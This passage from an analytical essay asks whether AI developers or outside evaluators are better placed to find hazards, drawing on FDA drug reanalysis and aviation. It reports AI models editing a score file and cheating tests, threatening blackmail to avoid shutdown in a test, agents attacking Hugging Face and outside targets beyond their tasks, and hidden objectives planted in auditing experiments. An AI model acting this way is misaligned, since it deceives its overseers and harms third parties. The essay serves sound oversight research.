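A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found results favouring the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds larger than a difference of 12 percentage points but describes the same figures. Heavily cited trials are not typical, since a success probably attracts more attention than a failure.

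None of this proves that companies falsify their results. A company may do its early research well and pay for large trials only of drugs likely to work. The 2017 review found that sponsored trials were at least as rigorous as others on most standard measures, and better at concealing which treatment each patient was taking. The bias may enter earlier, when the company decides what to compare its drug with and which outcomes to measure. An expert who checks only whether the company followed its trial plan would miss such a bias.

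### How the FDA reworks the data

The FDA asks companies for their data on each patient as well as their conclusions. A company sends one set of tables listing what the trial recorded about every patient, a second set prepared for the statistical analysis, and a guide to what each column means. For trials that began after 17 December 2016, the tables must follow standard formats, so a reviewer can use the same software on data from different companies. An FDA statistician can then recalculate the main result, check that the second set of tables follows from the first, and try other reasonable methods.

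Patients who drop out show why this is useful. In an invented trial, 200 patients start on a drug and 200 on a placebo. Because of side effects, 50 patients stop taking the drug, and 90 of the remaining 150 improve. In the placebo group, 10 drop out and 95 of the remaining 190 improve. If the company counts only the patients who finished, 60 per cent improved on the drug and 50 per cent on the placebo. If a reviewer counts everyone who started and treats dropouts as failures, 45 per cent improved on the drug and 47.5 per cent on the placebo. Neither calculation is always right, but the reviewer needs the records of the patients who left to compare them.

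Recalculating from the company's tables would not have exposed the problem in Study 329, because the tables already contained the misleading terms. To find such errors, the FDA's medical reviewers read case report forms and written accounts of deaths and other serious events, and its inspectors visit selected hospitals to compare the forms with patients' medical records.

In 2004 the FDA carried out a reanalysis similar to that of Study 329, but on a much larger scale. Companies had labelled suicidal behaviour inconsistently in their trials of antidepressants for children, so the agency asked specialists at Columbia University to reclassify the events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. It then combined the results of 24 trials, which included more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 per cent of those on antidepressants showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with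 2 per cent of those on placebos, though none of the patients killed themselves. The agency put its strongest warning on the drugs that October, eleven years before outside researchers published their reanalysis of Study 329.

Other regulators have mostly managed without repeating companies' analyses. The European Medicines Agency relied largely on companies' own analyses and detailed reports until 2022, when it began a pilot scheme to study patient-level data itself. Before then, it approved many of the same medicines as the FDA, which suggests that repeating the analysis does not often change the decision. Repeating it may still matter for the few drugs where the decision would change, and companies that know the FDA will rework their figures have a reason to be careful with them.

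American companies still submit these datasets in 2026, but reviewers may have less time to use them. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher meant to cut the final review of drugs that serve national priorities from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. That month it also introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that summarises reports of side effects and writes code, among other tasks. Recalculating a result from well-organised tables may take a statistician only a few days, but reading hundreds of case report forms takes much longer. A summary of side effects that uses the company's own terms will repeat any mistakes in those terms.

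## Whether frontier AI developers hold design knowledge of this kind

Frontier AI developers have made claims that resemble the builders' argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it exists largely because its founders thought safety research needed "frontier" systems. It gave four reasons. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

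Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company had done its best safety work with its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, theory alone cannot predict every problem, so the company also learns by releasing systems in steps and measuring what they do. *The Checklist*, a post from inside Anthropic, likewise says that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and lists a shortage of computing power and a botched training run among the threats to that access.

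These claims are mostly about having a capable model to study, which is different from having made it. The Oak Ridge researchers needed samples of reactor cladding to learn when it turned brittle, but did not need to have designed a reactor. Similarly, an outsider with access to Anthropic's newest model could look for dangers that appear only in large models. Neither company claimed otherwise. Anthropic planned to let an external organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, and Altman thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

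One remark in Anthropic's case comes closer to describing tacit design knowledge. The company said it wanted to build the "institutional knowledge" to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly. This would support the builders' argument only if the same knowledge also helped in finding hazards and a tester with full use of the model lacked it.

### Specified training, learned behaviour

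Boeing's engineers decided how far MCAS could move the tail of the 737 MAX, and a colleague could ask them why. Nobody makes such decisions about most of what a language model does. Its developers choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns one piece of text into the next. They collect a vast amount of text and run a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Further training rewards the kinds of answer the developers prefer, but they never set the weights one by one. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

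In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that developers understand little about the models they train. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Quoting his colleague Chris Olah, he described such systems as "grown more than they are built". He compared training a model to growing a plant, where the grower supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

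Amodei called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which may be a slight overstatement. Physicists did not fully understand the gas laser either, and drug companies sell medicines whose effects nobody can calculate. But the laser's makers had at least chosen each of its parts, whereas an AI model's parameters are set by training.

Developers therefore have plenty of know-how but little know-why. They can train a model that writes working programs, and can usually make it refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but they cannot explain how the weights produce either result. This makes the usual methods of hazard analysis hard to apply. An engineer doing an FMEA on a model could not fill in the first column, because no one assigned any particular weight a function that it could fail to perform. A fault tree is no easier, because if the top event is "the model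 helps someone make a weapon", the branches have to include the ways a user could trick the model into answering. Amodei wrote that there are a huge number of these tricks, known as jailbreaks, and that people can find them only in practice. The developer's staff look for them by trial and error, and anyone with access to the public product can do the same.

The premise that hazards hide in small details and interactions fits AI very well. It is much less true of AI that judging those details takes experience of designing the product, because the designers did not put the details there and so have no memory of them.

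Designers' knowledge counts for more in the software around the model. Engineers write the filters that screen users' requests and the code that controls which files or websites a model can access, and a fault tree suits that sort of system. Staff also know how they trained the model, which can help them work out where to look for problems. If a team had rewarded a model whenever its programs passed a set of tests, for example, it would have good reason to check whether the model had learned to edit the tests. A tester who didn't know about the reward might discover the problem later, or only by luck.

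### What interpretability had changed by 2026

Interpretability researchers try to look inside a model and see why it behaves as it does. If they succeeded, developers would have the know-why assumed in the builders' argument. Amodei compared the aim to a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for such methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but he would bet only on having a dependable way to diagnose very advanced systems within five to ten years. When he wrote, the company's researchers had found over 30 million "features", or patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found about 3 per cent at most.

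In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers found, for every word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. This let them list the words whose patterns were active at any moment. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered 8, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. The researchers call these patterns the J-space, which emerged during training without anyone at Anthropic designing it.

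The method exposed a weakness in one of the company's safety tests, in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, so an outsider who could read only its answers would have recorded a pass. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything, and when the researchers switched off patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

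Anthropic also applied the method to a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while the model typed the false figures. The method added less here, because anyone with a log of the session could see the model editing the file. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. With it removed, Claude still wrote fluently and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before, so a hazard could easily lie in the part the method does not read.

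People outside the company improved this work and could partly repeat it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who had no part in training Claude, recount several rounds of discussion with an Anthropic researcher. During these discussions, Anthropic changed its report, partly in response to their queries. Anthropic also released its code, with a demonstration on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a writer from outside Anthropic reproduced a small example on one of these models. None of the scientists Collins interviewed had got a laser working from written sources alone, but code records much more of a method than a journal article does. The outsiders still could not examine Claude itself, because Anthropic keeps its weights private.

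Other specialists have become less hopeful that anyone will fully understand a large model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) attributed the change partly to Anthropic's research on whether models notice that they are being tested, in which simple adjustments to a model's activity had worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

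Barez and colleagues are cautious for several reasons. Training one of the current tools on a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models are far bigger. Many of the tools also work on a simplified stand-in for the model, which may reach the same output by a different route, so a danger missing from the stand-in could still exist in the model. Researchers have misunderstood even small networks. In 2023 one team explained how networks had learned a type of algebra. In 2024 a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete.

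So developers have some know-why, but it is patchy. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. If these teams succeed, the builders' argument will be stronger for AI than it is now, because the methods require the model's weights, which usually only the developer has. A regulator could remove most of that advantage by requiring developers to let outsiders run the same tools.

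### What employees know

Employees also know a good deal about how their company trains its models. *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research blog post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders, divides this knowledge into three areas. Shlegeris, who drafted the post, works outside the AI companies but talks to their researchers all the time.

He thinks the most important area is safety practice. Staff know much more than he does about how their company trains a model to behave, which problems turn up and how colleagues deal with them. For example, the companies have published very little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He ranks the models' abilities second. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. He ranks technical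 advances last. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data before DeepMind published it, and knowing that rule would have helped outsiders forecast progress.

An employee could put nearly all of this in an email, whereas nobody could describe the grease on the sapphire physicists' thread. Outsiders lack the information because companies withhold it, as the laser scientists withheld their secrets. Companies do so because it is commercially valuable or sensitive, and outsiders with the legal power to demand records and answers would get most of it. An outsider's list may, however, omit skills that he has never seen anyone use.

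Shlegeris would also like to know how people inside a company react to evidence that a model has gone wrong, and whether they would decide well under pressure. He finds this hard to judge from outside, though it isn't secret. An official practising second-order oversight would need this same knowledge, and FAA staff learn similar things about engineers through years of contact.

AI companies do not publish all of their safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects differing accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported that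 Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Two Anthropic researchers said the company lets staff publish fairly freely, though they have to weigh the effort.

These are a few anecdotes, and staff may often leave work unpublished because they lack time. They may also think small engineering improvements are too dull to write up, although together these can add up to real progress. The Moscow physicists similarly left out the length of their thread.

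### How much the inside view is worth

Shlegeris guessed that knowing what an employee of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally learns would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The company staff he asked gave a similar answer on average. The figure is low partly because employees learn only their own company's secrets and have to wait like everyone else to hear about other companies', and partly because companies keep some information from their own staff. Even so, he thought a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between a researcher like him and the chief executive.

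Shlegeris isn't very sure of this estimate. He is also an unusually well-connected outsider, and an official who hears no gossip would be further behind. The estimate covers only information. It leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for research, and a crystal ball that supplies facts would not give anyone the skills that come from practice. Developers might therefore have a good deal of tacit knowledge that his method would miss.

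A delay of 2.5 months would hardly matter in aviation, where certifying a new type of aircraft takes years. It matters more when a developer releases a model soon after testing it, because an evaluator who is 2.5 months behind may still be thinking about the previous model.

Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, since competition pushes companies to release their models quickly, but he thinks it could later become much larger. A company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might get far enough ahead to keep its best models for internal use, and would then have less reason to show outsiders anything. Progress would also be faster, so the same delay would leave outsiders further behind. He worries that gossip might stop when the information matters most.

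In September 2026 another researcher tested the developers' claim about frontier access against published work. The researcher took 521 papers and posts on AI safety, dated 2019 to 2025, from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded how much each main result depended on access to the most capable models available at the time. It found enough evidence to grade 477.

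| Grade | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model needed | 59 | 12.4% |
| Smaller or older models were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| More capable models helped, but were not necessary | 157 | 32.9% |
| Frontier capability or access was necessary | 13 | 2.7% |

The frontier laboratories did better on influence. They had taken part in 36.3 per cent of the papers whose origin the researcher could establish, but in 52.0 per cent of those in the most cited quarter. About 30 per cent of the laboratories' papers were therefore highly cited, compared with about 16 per cent of everyone else's. Access to better models, larger budgets and famous names may each explain part of the difference. Among the highly cited papers, 7.3 per cent needed frontier access. The share was highest, at 8.9 per cent, in research on monitoring and controlling models, probably because a method for supervising a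 deceptive model is hard to test on one too weak to evade it.

The researcher had checked only ten of the grades by hand, and agreed with five. The other five differed by only one grade, however, and none involved the top grade. In a sample of 100 papers, instructions deliberately slanted towards the developers' view raised the top grade's share only to 5 per cent.

The choice of what to count is a bigger problem. The study leaves out work that stayed inside the companies, which probably depends on frontier models more than published work does. People also tend to pick questions they can answer with the models they have, so a question that only an insider could investigate may have produced no paper. The study also covers safety research in general, rather than only assessments of particular models. Someone can develop a good lie-detection method on a small open model, but they need access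 to a new model to find out whether it lies. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can do useful safety research, but only weak evidence that they can judge a developer's product without its cooperation.

### When a model writes the code

Engineers acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work, and AI now does a growing share of it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic issued a report called *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In it, the company reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into its shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own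 models to make those ratings.

Claude can write a large share of Anthropic's code without the staff writing less. If total output had risen fivefold, people who wrote a fifth of it would be writing as much as before, but they would be responsible for five times as much software. A careful reviewer learns something about a program, but usually less than its author, who remembers which alternatives failed. Engineers who mostly approve what Claude has written could lose their skill, as weapons designers might if they stopped designing. Anthropic's figures do not measure whether this has happened.

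The change could also make some knowledge easier for outsiders to get. Engineers often leave their reasons unwritten, but a coding model works in text, so the company can keep the instructions, intermediate steps and test results, and an outsider with permission could read them all. The model's explanations may be unreliable, because its stated reasons do not always match the calculation that produced its answer. Even so, an outside reviewer could use the same model that wrote the code, because whatever skill it has is in its weights, which the developer can copy or sell the use of. The FAA can't copy a Boeing engineer's skill in this way.

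If an outside evaluator used the developer's own model, the problem of shared assumptions would return. Suppose one copy of Claude writes a program to monitor other models, a second copy checks it for hazards, and the outside evaluator uses a third. Copies of one model would presumably share even more mistakes than the students who wrote the 27 programs. If, for illustration, 90 of every 100 hazards missed by the first check came from an assumption that every copy makes, and the third copy caught nine of the other ten, the outside check would still miss 91. The evaluator would do better to use another company's model or, for at least part of the job, a person.

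An AI developer whose engineers no longer knew its code well would also lose less know-why than an aircraft maker that relied on AI to write its flight controls, because the training code never contained the reasons for a language model's behaviour.

### The conditions that helped aviation

Manufacturer-run analysis has worked fairly well for airliners, but partly because of conditions that have little to do with the engineers' knowledge, and few of those conditions exist in frontier AI.

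| Condition | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | A new type mostly resembles earlier ones | Abilities can change suddenly as models grow |
| Long service | Nearly identical aircraft fly for decades | Developers often bring out a new leading model within months |
| Visible accidents | A crash is public, and state investigators publish their findings | Companies largely decide when to report worrying behaviour |
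| Profit tied to safety | Airlines cancel orders for a type with a bad name | Some customers pay for reliability, but the victims may not be customers |

Anthropic's most basic argument for frontier research was that large models differ in kind from smaller ones, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. If so, a model's good record is weaker evidence about its successor than an airliner's record is about a slightly modified version. Even in aviation, the record of older 737s could not have revealed problems with MCAS, because those planes did not have it.

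A model's short life matters less for common harms, because so many people use it. Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 50 million leads to serious injury. Over six months, it would hold about 1.8 billion conversations and cause about 36 injuries. But these injuries are easier to miss than a burning battery on an airliner, because an injured user may never tell the developer or may not connect the injury with the chatbot. If one in ten reports it, the developer gets three or four reports in six months, among a great many other complaints. By then it may have replaced the model without knowing whether the new one does the same thing. The developer has an advantage over outsiders because it holds the records of the conversations, but it has to think of searching them for injuries.

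The link between profit and safety is also weaker in AI than in aviation, where crashes kill paying passengers. Axios reports that the big AI companies know their models can carry out potentially catastrophic cyberattacks, and the victims could be people who are not the developer's customers. A developer may still gain from a reputation for safety, especially with corporate customers, but *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that this can give it a reason to keep a good safety method to itself. Similarly, a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw knowledge of safety as a competitive edge. One interviewee called the data "the new gold". If airlines and manufacturers had kept the problem with the Comet's square windows to themselves, other companies might have had to discover it on their own.

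Competition also shortens the time available for analysis. Airliner manufacturers waited decades before adopting composites, but Shlegeris doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model even as long as it held back GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore test the public product sooner, but everyone, including the developer's own staff, has less time to find its hazards before people start using it.

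## What builders and outsiders have each found in AI systems

Researchers can train an AI model to have a hidden flaw and then see who finds it. This is useful because a builder normally has both access to its product and the experience of having made it, while these exercises let researchers give people the access without the experience.

### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it to give high-scoring ones. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that exploits those mistakes will score well at the user's expense. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing such mistakes, for example a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They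 trained a model on the documents and then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. Between them they searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

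The successful teams found the flaw without having built the model, which counts against the claim that only builders know enough. But they were skilled AI researchers, and they knew that the model might have a hidden flaw. NIBSC's scientists had a similar advantage because they investigated TGN1412 after the trial had gone wrong.

The result is weaker evidence about access than it looks, because only one team had less access than the others. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail for another reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which it needed more. The data may have mattered more, since it included documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. A company whose model had learned a bad behavior by accident probably wouldn't have such documents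 to search.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise with an AI investigator instead of human teams. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each version and use one additional tool at a time. It made 16 attempts with each tool on each version. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

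| What the investigator could do | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Hold an ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue raw text, using varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without access to the model's weights. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of versions that were easier to audit, but they often made the investigator perform worse on harder ones. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence and the investigator ignored it or could not tell it from noise. Evidently, using access to a model's internals well takes skill but does not require having built the model.

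These figures do not contradict the Anthropic exercise, because none of the 13 sets of tools let the investigator search the training data. The scoring was also generous, since a human team that reported ten suspicions to a company, with only one correct, would have raised nine false alarms.

The value of seeing inside a model also depends on what is wrong with it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI auditor looking for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. All three tools that examined a model's internal activity helped when the bias concerned race, but one of them lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points when the bias concerned age, so an auditor who does not know what is wrong cannot choose the right tool in advance.

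### A hazard that nobody planted

In 2025 Betley and colleagues, who worked outside the AI companies, found an unplanned hazard in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. After they trained it further on examples of code with security holes, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. They did not need the model's weights because OpenAI sells this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, as a service.

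*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also recounts that when Betley and colleagues presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, the malicious behaviour largely disappeared. The behaviour therefore depended on the code's stated purpose as well as its faults.

OpenAI's researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training it on bad code. When a model trained to give bad car advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

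OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a search for why GPT-4o misbehaved after bad training. The researchers used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. They picked the 1,000 that had grown most after the bad training, then strengthened each one to see whether it made the original model misbehave. Ten had a strong effect. The most powerful, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. The paper also reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a model spoiled by insecure code back to normal on their test.

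Finding the explanation required GPT-4o's weights and some of its original training data, which outsiders did not have. Outsiders could still study the effect in other models, and OpenAI recommended a set of open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training acted through one internal pattern that existed before that training began. Blocking the pattern during training cut the rate of malicious answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

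OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment has continued to change. Its paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the bad training also weakens some patterns inside the model, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. OpenAI designed the fine-tuning service, but its staff had to investigate the effect much as an outsider would, with better tools.

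### Who reported what first

Several of the findings below concern AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that does similar work.

| Finding | Who reported it first | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code makes GPT-4o malicious (2025) | Outside researchers | OpenAI found internal patterns that control the effect |
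| Agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (July 2026) | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later |
| Models break into three real organisations during cyber tests (July 2026) | Anthropic, their developer | |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside its task in a simulation (September 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | |
| GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably keep to what it is authorised to do (September 2026) | OpenAI's internal tests, according to press reports | |
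| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (autumn 2026) | Anthropic | METR reviewed internal data and agreed |

The table is weak evidence about whether builders or outsiders are better at finding hazards, because outside evaluators usually publish what they find and companies can choose not to. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, public reports may cover only a small part of what OpenAI's staff have seen.

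The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could notice an intruder without knowing how OpenAI had trained the agents, but OpenAI was much better placed to identify them because it held the records of what they had done. Similarly, in the Eprex case, doctors saw the illness and the manufacturer looked for the cause.

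OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators' access was valuable, but three people working eight hours a day for six days would have only about seven seconds for each item, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

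The British institute's test is a better example of an independent check. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran it in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute could measure this behaviour without explaining it, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the model before release and without its filters.

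GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case in the builders' favour. According to press reports, OpenAI's internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, and the company shelved the planned October release. Outsiders could not have tested the model without OpenAI's permission. But the decision followed a summer of public incidents, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have responded to the same results in the same way a year earlier.

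Outside testing can cause the harm it is meant to measure if it connects a model to real computers by mistake. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April, for its models' three break-ins, and in August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Outside evaluators also make analytical errors. In March 2026 METR corrected its method for estimating how long a task AI models can complete, which cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents cheated on some of its tests that they had apparently passed.

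### Anthropic's speed, seen from inside and outside

The finding about Anthropic's pace gives the best comparison of what people learn with different amounts of access. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

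Someone with only the public models could have reached a different answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public scores could be read as one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, although people inside the companies had been describing one. The insiders' claims turned out to be well founded, but outsiders had no good way to tell them from boasting until they saw the data.

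METR and Anthropic also disagreed about what the data meant. Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both organisations had seen the same evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. If building the models had given Anthropic decisive knowledge, it could have settled the question by explaining it.

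Readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

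Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from the company's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing and left the text almost untouched. A company can easily leave a review alone when the reviewers have seen few of its secrets. Deeper access probably improves an evaluator's judgement but makes it harder for the public to check.

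### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had already tried a broader assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

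The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. Companies could remove or anonymise confidential information, and METR mentioned these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave at any point before approving disclosures, and METR would not have told the public. If a company with alarming results had dropped out, readers would have seen a report on the other three and had no reason to suspect that a fourth had taken part.

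METR acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader of the summary commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." FAA officials have a similar reason to avoid quarrels with manufacturers, but they can withhold a certificate, while METR can only decline to take part.

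METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have kept going against a determined effort to stop them. Model tests alone could not support that judgement, because it also depended on how well each company monitored its agents and how it would respond. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and found weaknesses in it. Anthropic's own engineers had built and worked with that software, so the finding is a small piece of evidence in favor of outside testing.

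According to *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for its evidence.

### What each level of access reveals

The 2025 and 2026 cases suggest what an outsider can do at each access level.

| What the outsider may use | What outsiders have found with it | What remains hard to see |
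|---|---|---|
| The public product, including paid fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment | Unreleased models and how the company uses them |
| Weights and activations | Patterns behind emergent misalignment, in models open to study | Why the developer trained the model as it did |
| Training data, together with weights | A planted objective | Hazards that left no obvious trace in the data |
| Company records and staff | The faster pace of research at Anthropic | Whatever the company withholds, or nobody there has noticed |

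An evaluator with many permissions may still lack enough access. The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' messages but had little time. Permission to speak to staff is less useful if the company chooses which staff.

Apollo Research evaluates models for signs that they deceive their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that outsiders have usually tested a model just before its public release, too late to have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The company was already using the model by then. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Leveson made a similar argument about timing to explain why designers should analyse hazards themselves, but Apollo concludes that outsiders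 should come in earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

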